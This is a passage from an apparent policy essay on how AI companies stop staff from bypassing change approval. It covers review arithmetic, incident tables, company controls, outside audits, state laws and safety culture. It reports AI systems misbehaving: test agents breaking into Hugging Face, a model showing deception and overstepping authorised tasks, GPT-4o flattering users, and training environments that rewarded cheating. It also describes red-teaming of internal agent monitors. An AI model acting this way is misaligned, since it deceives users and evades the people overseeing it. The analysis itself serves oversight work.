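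The comparison with software has limits. A nurse may do these checks many times in a shift, at a bedside, with patients waiting, while a reviewer of prompt edits can spend an hour on one edit and run tests before approving it. Even so, the hospital evidence gives reason to doubt that requiring a signature will add much judgement.

### What a hurried or deferential reviewer costs

In the earlier example, 100 people at a company can edit a prompt, and each has a 1 per cent chance of trying to make a harmful edit without approval in a given year. If nothing stops them, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 per cent. If the publishing system refuses any edit that a reviewer has not approved, and reviewers wrongly approve 5 per cent of harmful edits, each person's chance of succeeding falls to 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.0005. The chance that at least one of the 100 succeeds is then 1 − (1 −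 0.0005)^100, or about 5 per cent.

That improvement depends on enforcement. If the approval rule is only written down, people who break it never ask a reviewer, so even skilled reviewers have no chance to stop them.

The estimate also assumes that reviewers wrongly agree to only 5 per cent of harmful edits, which is far better than reviewers managed in the code experiments. Suppose that a fifth of edits go to a reviewer who is in a hurry and wrongly agrees half the time, while the other reviews are as careful as before. The average rate of wrong agreement rises to 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 14 per cent, and the yearly chance that a harmful edit succeeds rises to about 13 per cent. If instead half the harmful edits come from people senior to their reviewer, and reviewers wrongly agree to 40 per cent of those out of deference, the chance is about 20 per cent.

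A route that the check doesn't cover has a similar effect. If one in ten harmful edits goes through a system with no review, careful reviewers on the other routes can't catch those edits. In the same way, CrowdStrike's content updates went through a system with no staging.

| Situation | Share of harmful edits that get through | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is only written down | 100% | 63% |
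| Reviewers do no better than those in the 2022 experiment who had no special instructions and missed the password flaw | 79% | 55% |
| Half the edits come from senior people | 22.5% | 20% |
| A tenth of the edits use a route with no review | 14.5% | 14% |
| A fifth of the edits reach a hurried reviewer | 14% | 13% |
| Every edit reaches a careful reviewer | 5% | 5% |

Requiring a second reviewer helps less if she knows that the first has approved, as she usually does. If each reviewer wrongly approves 5 per cent of harmful edits and they judge independently, 0.25 per cent of those edits get through, and the yearly chance that one succeeds falls to about 0.25 per cent. If knowing about the first approval makes the second reviewer wrongly agree half the time, the yearly chance is about 2.5 per cent, ten times as high. A company could keep more of the benefit by hiding the first decision until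 the second reviewer has made her own.

The calculation also assumes the 1 per cent stays fixed, although a check may change how people behave. Some engineers won't attempt an edit they expect a colleague to refuse. Others may take less care with their own work because they expect the reviewer to catch any mistake, as Zhao and colleagues suggest nurses sometimes do.

When review is enforced, reviewers refuse many of the changes that engineers might otherwise have deployed without approval. Any unsafe change they wrongly approve affects users exactly as if it had bypassed review.

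### The controls against known cases

The table below gives estimates of how the controls might have affected 11 of the cases described so far. A control counts as blocking a change if the system would have rejected it, or if a second person would very likely have done so. It counts as slowing or limiting a change if the harm would have come later, affected fewer people or taken more effort to cause. The last column lists controls that would have left evidence and done little else. The estimates assume that the company applied each control to the route the change took.

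Enforced approval looks most useful where one person, or an agent using one person's account, acted directly on a live system. Of these controls, only staged rollout might have helped with GPT-4o, and only if OpenAI had been measuring flattery.

| Case | Would probably have blocked it | Would have slowed or limited it | Would only have recorded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Street View cars collect private data, 2006–10 | A system that refused the code until a company lawyer approved it | None of these | Code review that looked only for bugs |
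| Levandowski alters Google's self-driving software, 2011 | Cars that ran only reviewed and signed software | Temporary access | Logged emergency access |
| Knight Capital misses a server, 2012 | A second check that all eight servers matched | An automatic halt at a trading limit | Emails that nobody treated as alerts |
| An intern allegedly tampers with ByteDance's training code, 2024 | Enforced code review | Temporary access | A log of changes |
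| CrowdStrike's update crashes computers, July 2024 | A test of the file in the program that reads it | Staged rollout with automatic reversal | A second signature, since the fault was hard to see |
| Grok's prompt shields Musk and Trump, February 2025 | Review by someone who read every line | Staged rollout, if testers asked about Musk | Ordinary review, which the edit apparently passed |
| GPT-4o flatters users, April 2025 | None of these | Staged rollout, if it measured flattery | Two-person approval, since many people had agreed |
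| Grok brings up "white genocide", May 2025 | Review that the publishing system enforced | Staged rollout, if someone read the replies | Logged emergency access |
| Amazon's Kiro reportedly deletes a live environment, December 2025 | Two-person approval for deleting live systems | Temporary access limited to the task | A log under the engineer's name |
| A Meta employee follows an agent's bad advice, March 2026 | Two-person approval for changes that expose data | Temporary access limited to the task | A log under the employee's name |
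| OpenAI's test agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026 | None of these | Separate temporary credentials for each test run | Two-person approval, since staff had agreed to continue |

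## What AI companies have in place and who checks it

These controls work only if a company applies them to the routes its engineers use to deploy changes. Outsiders can rarely see whether it has, and rely mostly on what the company publishes. In May 2025 xAI promised extra checks to prevent employees from changing Grok's prompt without review, but its announcement didn't explain how the checks would work. Google has described in detail a mechanism it uses, including which services may opt out of Borg's block on unreviewed programs. The best evidence would be a test in which somebody with an engineer's access tries to put an unapproved change into production and an outsider reports the result. There have been few outside tests of AI companies' internal controls, and they have mostly looked at whether an AI agent, rather than an employee, could misbehave.

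### Who can refuse a release

Company leaders make the final decision on a release at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but an outsider can't infer from this what would make them refuse. Nathan Calvin, a campaigner on AI safety, complains that the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk, whatever its rivals did. In the exchange that followed, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Amodei has a point, since a rule written for one generation of models may fit the next one badly. But the change leaves refusal to the judgement of people who also have to worry about revenue and competitors.

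In September 2026, OpenAI's leaders refused to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October, after it fell short of company standards in alignment tests. These tests check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so the refusal probably delayed its new flagship by a few weeks.

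In this case the gate held. Unlike with GPT-4o's flattery, OpenAI had measured the behaviour that worried it, and it acted on the results.

The decision tested whether OpenAI's leaders would turn down their own product, not whether one engineer could have released GPT-6.1 Astra to users anyway, for example by changing the setting that determines which model answers. Nobody is known to have tried. Whether an attempt would have worked depends on how many people could change that setting and whether the software would have checked that the model had passed its review.

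### Who can reach the weights

Anthropic groups its protections into AI Safety Levels. The third level, ASL-3, includes a security standard meant to stop most attackers from stealing a model's weights. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report, the first in a series it expects to continue every three to six months. Delaney and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission that sophisticated insiders "remain out of scope for ASL-3" because "defending against such actors requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

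Anthropic's scaling policy has defined a "sophisticated insider" as someone who has or can request access to systems that process model weights. If the February report used the term in that sense, the standard excluded many of the employees best placed to tamper with a model, however ordinary their skills. In that case, Anthropic was not claiming to be able to stop them from stealing the model. The standard is about theft, so the exclusion doesn't prove that one of these employees could change what Claude says to users.

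Anthropic says a security drive that began in April 2026 cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. The company didn't say how large the cut was, so outsiders can't estimate how far the risk of misuse fell. In its description of the drive, published at the end of August, Anthropic didn't claim that it could now defend against sophisticated insiders.

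OpenAI states a broader aim in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which Delaney and colleagues quote as saying that safeguards must be robust to malicious actors "either internal or external". Stating this goal does not show that OpenAI has met it. More concretely, OpenAI lists multi-party approval among its controls on unreleased weights and reportedly requires several people to approve code before anyone merges it. Both controls would meet the basic test of two-person approval if software enforces them.

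The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes possible protections for internal deployments in which a model might undermine human control. The framework calls these protections illustrative, so they are not commitments, and they address danger from the model rather than from an engineer. Google's general rule for code on Borg is a more concrete protection against an engineer at the company.

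A rule based on Meta's narrow definition of an internal model would not cover a public model that a Meta engineer had given special access to the company's systems. xAI promised extra checks only for prompt edits.

### What changed after the 2026 incidents

The test incidents of 2026 led Anthropic and OpenAI to change how they contain their models, and some of the changes also limit what a careless engineer can do. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI committed to pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks. Anthropic paused outside hacking evaluations of its unreleased models. It also paused its riskier training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, for several weeks.

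Before restarting its own hacking evaluations, Anthropic installed a classifier, a program that detects when a model aggressively probes the edges of its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest hacking tests to stronger isolation. These protections would still work if an engineer had set up the environment wrongly.

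Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to blocking internet access by default, verifying the configuration before every evaluation, and watching the model's actions live. It also asked them to tell the model not to use the internet, rather than tell it that there is no internet access, because a model that believes it is offline may conclude that a real website is part of the simulation. The UK's AI Security Institute no longer allows internet access by default in its hacking tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

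Fewer of the changes apply to staff. Anthropic's computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default, so an engineer is less likely to leave a connection open by mistake. Software reviews changes to infrastructure code before anyone merges them. No second person has to agree, but software isn't affected by fatigue or a colleague's seniority. At the end of August, Anthropic was still building controls intended to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. These controls may do little to stop an engineer who does so deliberately.

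The strictest change came before Anthropic had discovered any of the incidents. In spring 2026 its staff were producing training environments faster than the company could vet them, and some environments rewarded models for cheating. In April Anthropic stopped all changes to its production training environments for roughly a month. It flagged more than 10 per cent of them for problems and required every repaired environment to pass a new review before anyone could train on it again. This applied change management to model training, where one person's faulty addition can affect how the finished model behaves everywhere. The length of the halt suggests how disruptive it is to add review after a backlog has built up.

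Other disclosures suggest that Anthropic did not always know whether its controls were on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the company's admission, in its August 2026 risk report, that the filters had been off for contractors' exchanges with its models for eleven months. The same report disclosed an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources, which Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists among the report's notable admissions. Neither disclosure is evidence that somebody bypassed approval. But if Anthropic can leave a filter off for eleven months, it might also take a long time to notice that an engineer had switched one off.

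Anthropic was also slow to notice the test incidents. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out in a letter that the earliest incident Anthropic had described to it went undetected for roughly three months. The office argued that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That was a fair criticism of the monitoring at the time, since Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure.

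Anthropic's later search was far more thorough. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 481 million records for signs of internet access, followed by Claude's review of the 9.2 million flagged records. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as severe. Finding the known incidents is some evidence that the method works, though four cases are a small test. A similar search could also find past rule-breaking by staff if the company had logged the relevant actions and knew what to look for.

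### What outside reviewers found

METR has done much of the outside checking. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents working inside AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and METR doesn't list xAI as a participant.

METR also reviews Anthropic's own risk reports. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the danger of AI automating AI research, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Outside review can therefore affect at least what a company writes.

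On 20 October, METR published its review of the August report's section on misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They considered the report's evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

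The reviewers' doubts about monitoring matter most for lone engineers. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public report led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Companies rely on monitoring to catch what approval misses, including an agent that an engineer has given too much access. Weak monitoring would give such an agent more time to do damage.

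Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also veto publication or redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and METR says the company's feedback led only to minor changes. Because Anthropic could have blocked the review, its criticism is more convincing than praise would have been, although readers can't know what a vetoed review would have contained.

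METR's access has since improved. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that on 15 October Anthropic announced it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. The METR staff also got company hardware and workspace, and Anthropic gave up its veto over the publication of their risk analysis.

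Anthropic kept the right to redact, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that this evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers that redactions had occurred. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. Readers of both documents have to trust METR's judgement where they can't see its evidence, though that is still better than having to trust the company's.

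Outside testers have also attacked the software that monitors internal AI agents at Anthropic and OpenAI, and found weaknesses at both companies, according to METR (2026) and Rein and Kaufman (2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*). The testers were studying what a misbehaving model could do, but they were people with inside access, so their results are also some evidence of what a determined employee could do. At OpenAI they tested the system as it stood on 21 July, before the company had finished changing it.

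None of this work was designed to test whether one engineer could edit a prompt, switch models or widen a rollout without approval. The table below sorts some of the companies' controls by the kind of evidence for them.

| Control | Company | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory review of prompt edits | xAI | A promise from May 2025, after somebody got around an earlier review |
| Safeguards that withstand malicious insiders | OpenAI | A stated aim |
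| Controls against accidentally running less protected agents | Anthropic | Still under construction at the end of August 2026 |
| Multi-party approval for access to unreleased weights | OpenAI | The company lists it among its controls |
| Fewer accounts with standing access to weights | Anthropic | The company reports a reduction but gives no numbers |
| Refusal to run unreviewed programs | Google | A detailed description, with exemptions for some machine-learning work |
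| Leaders' power to refuse a release | OpenAI | Leaders used it on GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 |
| Monitoring of internal AI agents | Anthropic and OpenAI | Outsiders tested it and found weaknesses |

### What a report on insiders would contain

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published a guide in April 2026 to what companies should report about their internal use of AI. Delaney and colleagues, who wrote it, borrow a scheme from criminal investigation, asking whether an AI model or an employee has the means to do serious harm, a motive to do it and an opportunity to do it undetected.

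An insider's means are her own skills plus any help the company's models give her that public models wouldn't. A company could measure that help by comparing how well people do dangerous tasks with each kind of model, or by testing whether its internal models refuse harmful requests from staff. Evidence about motive includes background checks, the number of people the company has flagged as a concern, and every known violation of security rules. Evidence about opportunity would include who can use, retrain or copy each model, whether the company logs what they do, and which sensitive operations need more than one person's authorisation.

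The guide predicts that arguments about means will weaken as models improve, because a model that can't help with an attack this year may be able to next year. It treats arguments about opportunity as stronger if the company regularly has people try to get past its controls. For the kind of bypass that happened at xAI, opportunity is nearly all that matters, because editing a prompt takes no special skill and an engineer who thinks she is helping has no motive that a background check would reveal.

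The guide asks for some figures that would replace guesses, including approximate numbers of employees and contractors at each level of access and how many of them can use versions of a model with reduced safety filters. The count of security violations would give some indication of how often people try to bypass controls, though it would miss undetected violations.

Even a clean record would be limited evidence that employees will keep following the rules. Suppose a company reports that 200 people had access to an unreleased model for a year and that none of them broke the rules. If each person had a 1.5 per cent chance of doing so, the company should expect three violations a year, but there would still be about a one in twenty chance of having none. The clean year makes a rate much higher than 1.5 per cent unlikely, but at that rate the chance of at least one violation the following year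 is 95 per cent. The record would be reassuring only after several clean years, or if far fewer people had access.

The public would see little of this. Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies send the section on insiders to regulators as a confidential annex, because a description of the defences could help an employee get past them. Confidentiality is reasonable for details such as how monitoring works, but less so for a rough count of people. Charnock and colleagues also want companies to disclose approximately how many employees can use internal models, how senior those employees are, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They suggest publishing summaries and giving sensitive details to regulators or other trusted outsiders.

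The guide would also miss some bypasses, because it is about catastrophic harm and concentrates on internal systems riskier than anything the company has released. A company could follow the guide closely and never mention an unapproved edit to a public chatbot's prompt. The edit might appear in the count of security violations, but only if the company treats its prompt rules as security rules.

### What the law requires

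California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The plan must describe how the company handles risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight, and how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or copying by insiders or outsiders. Companies must consider whether their protections are adequate before they use a model extensively in-house, and must report on internal risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

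New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same text on internal use, according to Delaney and colleagues, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) states that the law will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, require them to report critical incidents within 72 hours, and allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

Neither state sets a minimum standard for the plan, but a company has to write one, publish it and follow it. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to make them vague. A company that promised two-person approval for every change to an unreleased model could break the law by allowing a single exception. If it had promised only "appropriate controls", it could legally let one engineer make the same change alone.

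Anthropic's critics say it has responded to the second incentive. Besides its Responsible Scaling Policy, it has a separate "frontier compliance framework". According to Mowshowitz, Calvin calls this framework weaker than the policy and says it has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defends both the framework and the changes to the policy as necessary for flexibility. He also says Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one California passed. Calvin and Amodei may both be right, since a company can want stricter rules for everyone and still avoid being the only one bound by them.

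The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires companies that sign it to "protect against insider threats" (Appendix 4.4). These threats include models that sabotage the company's work or copy themselves out of its systems. Signatories must also describe their security measures to the European AI Office. The code binds only signatories, and other companies can use different means to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act doesn't specify whether its rules cover models that a company uses only internally, although the code's definition of "use" includes use by the company itself.

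An Illinois law, SB 315, will require annual independent audits of large AI developers starting in 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to do so. It was signed in July 2026 and takes effect at the start of 2027. An auditor who compares a company's conduct with its own plan could discover that engineers routinely skip a promised approval, but if the audit is limited to that comparison, the auditor could do nothing about a plan that never promised approval.

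The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

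| Rule | What it requires on internal use, insiders or audits | Minimum standard or own plan |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A published plan that covers internal use and the protection of unreleased weights | Own plan |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Nearly the same as SB 53 on internal use | Own plan |
| EU Code of Practice | Protection against insider threats, from people or models | Minimum, for companies that sign |
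| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Independent audits every year from 2028 | A minimum for outside checking |
| White House accord, voluntary | Safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 | Minimum, for companies that agree |

Both state laws on internal use are about catastrophic risk, so they probably wouldn't cover an edit like either of xAI's. The standards due in January could, because a company's internal controls normally include rules about who may change a live system. Their effect would depend largely on the wording, since the review process xAI had in May 2025 would have met a standard that required only a documented process, but not one that required software to refuse unapproved changes.

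## Whether workplace culture prevents bypassing

Software can block an unapproved change, but it can't make an engineer ask a colleague whether an idea is sensible, make the colleague object if it isn't, or make someone who has just broken a chatbot admit it before users complain. Whether people do these things depends partly on what they have seen happen to others who did, which is much of what people mean by workplace culture.

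In February 2025, xAI said that the employee who edited Grok's prompt hadn't fully absorbed the company's culture. Nobody can check an explanation like that unless "culture" refers to something observable. A company could measure at least the four aspects of culture below.

| What to observe | What a company could measure | A bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| What it rewards | Promotions of people who delayed a launch over a safety concern, compared with people who launched on time | Performance reviews mention launch dates but not safety |
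| What happens to rule-breakers | Penalties for junior and senior staff who broke the same rule | A new hire loses his job for something a star engineer does every month |
| How fast someone answers a question | The typical wait, including nights and weekends | Engineers have stopped asking |
| Whether junior staff can stop a release | How often one has tried, and what happened to her afterwards | Nobody has ever tried |

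Levandowski, for example, stayed at Google for years after the reported crash, and colleagues who knew about it could have inferred that the restriction mattered little.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from past disasters, warns companies not to treat safety culture as a component they can install with a predictable effect. Culture influences which actions staff see as legitimate, but someone still has to take those actions. Giving every junior engineer the right to stop a release achieves little if none of them dares to use it.

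### What safety-climate research found

Since 1980, researchers have studied something close to this called safety climate, which is workers' shared view of how much priority safety gets over an organisation's other goals. They usually measure it with questionnaires. According to *Safety Doesn’t Happen by Accident*, safety climate might affect behaviour because workers notice what their employer rewards and treat safety as secondary if productivity comes first.

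*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) combined dozens of studies from settings including factories, oil platforms and hospitals. It reports correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. Some of the studies compared individual workers and others compared work groups.

| Relationship | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Better safety climate and following safety rules | 0.48 | 0.40 |
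| More work pressure and following safety rules | −0.20 | −0.38 |
| Better safety climate and accidents or injuries | −0.14 | −0.39 |

A correlation of 0.48 is fairly large for this kind of research. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 66 of every 100 workers who rate the climate above average will also follow rules better than average, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. The group figures for rule-following are less certain because each comes from only three or four studies.

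Personality seems to matter less than safety climate. Conscientiousness correlated only 0.18 with safe behaviour overall, compared with 0.49 for safety climate. This suggests that a company can't prevent most rule-breaking just by hiring careful people.

In the individual-level studies of safety climate, 92 per cent of the measures of behaviour and injuries came from workers' own answers. This weakens the evidence, because someone who likes her employer may give flattering answers about both the employer and herself. But self-reporting doesn't explain all of the correlation between safety climate and injuries, which was somewhat stronger in medical and official records (−0.20) than in workers' own accounts (−0.13).

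Cause and effect are harder to establish. *Safety Climate and Injuries* points out that researchers often measured the climate after the injuries had happened. A crew that has just watched a colleague get hurt will probably think less of its employer's attitude to safety, which would produce the same correlation even if climate had no effect on injuries. *Enhancing hospital safety* found a strong link (a coefficient of 0.62) between safety climate and safe behaviour in hospitals, but says that researchers have not yet definitively established causality.

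According to *Safety Compliance in a Sample of Italian Mechanical Companies*, the psychologist James Reason showed that deliberate violations of rules on protective equipment were closely related to safety climate, unlike slips of attention. Most bypasses are deliberate, so climate should matter more for them than for a mistake like missing a server, as Knight Capital's technician did. *Multilevel Safety Climate and Safety Performance in the Construction Industry* cites a study in which unsafe behaviour was more strongly related to tension between getting work done and working safely than to workers' views of their managers or colleagues. If that holds in software, postponing a launch would prevent more bypasses than urging engineers to be responsible.

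These findings may not hold in software. A factory worker who ignores a rule may lose a finger, while an engineer who edits a prompt risks no injury and may never meet anyone the edit harms. She might therefore depend more than a factory worker on signals from her employer, or she might care less about the rule whatever her employer does, and none of these studies can show which.

Training is easier to evaluate than culture. *How Does Training Contribute to Workplace Safety?* combined 157 studies and found an overall benefit of 0.78 standard deviations, with a larger effect of 1.18 on what trainees learned. This suggests that training could help a new hire who doesn't know that agents need the security team's consent. An engineer who already knows the rule but is under pressure to have a demonstration ready by Monday would learn little from it.

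### Just culture

Managers affect workplace culture most visibly when they decide how to treat someone who broke a rule. In a "just culture", an idea common in aviation and health care, they judge people by what they knew and chose to do rather than by how badly it turned out.

The usual version of just culture treats error, risky habit and recklessness differently. An engineer who changes the live server when she meant to change the test server has made an error, and managers should support her and make the two servers harder to confuse. One who borrows a colleague's login because the whole team does has a risky habit. Managers should talk to him about the danger and find out why the team finds the rule hard to follow. Recklessness means knowingly taking a serious risk without a good reason, and it calls for discipline. *Reconciling Safety and Safeguarding in Health and Social Care* stresses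 that a just culture doesn't tolerate gross negligence or destructive acts, so such a culture would not have protected the ByteDance intern if the allegations against him are true.

The February edit to Grok is harder to classify. Around the same time, xAI staff had dealt with another embarrassing answer by adding a line to the prompt, so the employee who made the edit may have thought this was how the company fixed such problems. Before anyone blamed the employee in public, a just-culture inquiry would have examined that possibility and how one person's edit could go live without anyone confirming it.

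The categories are hard to apply consistently. *Reconciling Safety and Safeguarding* notes that professional groups disagree about what is acceptable, and that hindsight leads people to judge an act by the severity of its outcome. Suppose two engineers each send all traffic to a half-tested model on a Friday night, and only one model misbehaves. Both engineers took the same risk and should get the same treatment, but in most companies the one whose model misbehaved would probably get a reprimand, while the other might get thanks for meeting the deadline.

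Health-care research gives good reason to expect a just culture to help. Staff hold back error reports because they fear punishment or doubt that anything will improve, according to *Assessment of nurse's perceived just culture*. *Identifying interventions to improve hand hygiene compliance in the intensive care unit* warns that punitive measures such as warning letters may lead people to cover up mistakes.

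There is less direct evidence that adopting a just culture reduces harm. Badran, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *From blame to learning*, trained head nurses in its principles at a Cairo hospital and measured silence and error reporting among their staff before and after. The study had no comparison group, so other changes at the hospital could have affected the results. *Out of this world*, a paper on what surgeons could learn from NASA, says that the UK's National Health Service is still a long way behind other high-risk organisations in adopting a just culture.

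A programme that reduces bypassing can look like a failure if it also makes engineers more willing to report it. Suppose engineers make 100 unapproved changes a year and report 20 of them. The company stops punishing honest reports, and the next year they make 80 and report 48. Bypasses have fallen by a fifth, but reported bypasses have more than doubled. If a manager's bonus depends on keeping the reported number low, the manager benefits when engineers are afraid to report.

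Leniency could also invite abuse, since an engineer who expects to be forgiven may act first and confess later. The category of recklessness partly deals with this, because someone who plans to confess knows that she is breaking the rule, but it can be hard to prove that she planned it.

### What technology companies reward

Amazon shows how a reward can change behaviour in ways managers didn't intend. Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* reports that Amazon wanted 80 per cent of its developers to use AI every week and closely monitored progress towards that target. In The Asia Business Daily's *Amazon Encourages Use of In-house AI Tool 'Kiro'*, Amazon said it shared AI adoption and best practices with staff "during review cycles and throughout the year".

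By May 2026, some Amazon employees were using an in-house product, MeshClaw, to automate unnecessary tasks so that managers would see them using more AI, according to Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026). In *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*, Osmonbekov (2026) adds that employees were competing on an unofficial leaderboard, which Amazon closed that month.

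Osmonbekov describes the concern at Amazon as one about computing costs, but there is also a security problem. MeshClaw's agents can connect to workplace software and act on the user's behalf, so an agent run only to raise a score may still have access to real systems. Running a permitted tool for this reason is not a unilateral bypass, and no published account attributes the Kiro outage in December 2025 to the usage target. But the target encouraged engineers to use more agents without encouraging them to limit what those agents could access.

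Amazon has since changed its message. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) told engineers that measures such as AI usage and lines of code were "deeply flawed" and could do damage if managers used them as targets. Terkowitz also told engineers to report where AI doesn't help their work, calling this "a finding, not a failing", which is sensible given that people had been pretending otherwise. However, Amazon is keeping the measures because it finds that they correlate with results, and its engineers will learn more about how managers use them from their next performance review than from the memo.

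Pressure for output can also weaken the checks a company already has. An anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan that people were becoming so reliant on AI that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". This is one person's impression, but if the habit is common, the peer review that Amazon made mandatory after the Kiro outage may catch fewer problems than the company hopes. Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* that a team at AWS took a new AI model from concept to public release in less than a week. Nothing suggests that the team skipped a required approval, but a week leaves little time to raise doubts.

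The wider technology industry has similar priorities. In the EY poll, 85 per cent of executives put speed to market ahead of exhaustive checks, and 78 per cent said AI adoption was outpacing their organisation's ability to manage the risks. The poll also found that 42 per cent said stopping an important project that had failed its safety or ethical standards would require the board or the chief executive. At those companies, a junior engineer's concern would have to reach that level before it could stop such a project.

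At Anthropic and OpenAI, some staff are more cautious than their leaders. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be safely released. Some feared executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us" and mentioned a recent delay in training a model.

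People who talk to reporters may be unhappier than their colleagues, and Mills does not say how many disagree with them. The release they fear is also an authorised one, which respect for the approval process would not prevent. An engineer who thinks her company is reckless is unlikely to release a model to users without permission, but she might feel justified in acting alone to stop one, for example by disabling it. The unilateralist's curse applies to her as much as to a colleague who releases a model without permission.

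AI companies publish little about their workplace culture. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rated the safety plans of 12 AI companies and gave eight of them 10 per cent or less for risk culture. Microsoft did better on reporting concerns, with 75 per cent, because it describes channels that offer anonymity and protection from retaliation. These scores measure what companies have written down, so a company with a healthy culture could score badly.

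### Objecting and reporting

A researcher interviewed in Safety+Health's *'Safety voice'* said several studies had found that more than half of employees don't speak up when they see a problem.

Having more witnesses to an engineer's shortcut may not make an objection more likely, because people often leave an awkward conversation to somebody else. If a lone witness has a 40 per cent chance of objecting, three witnesses who each independently have that same chance would produce at least one objection with probability 1 − 0.6^3, or about 78 per cent. But if each one's chance falls to 15 per cent because the others are there, the combined chance is about 39 per cent, roughly the same as with one witness.

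Employees who raise concerns about their employer can risk their money or their jobs. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recount how Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and Sayidali and colleagues argue that this uncertainty itself sends a message to everyone still at the company.

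In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter about this problem. Ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report lawbreaking, but most of the dangers that worried the signers didn't involve breaking the law.

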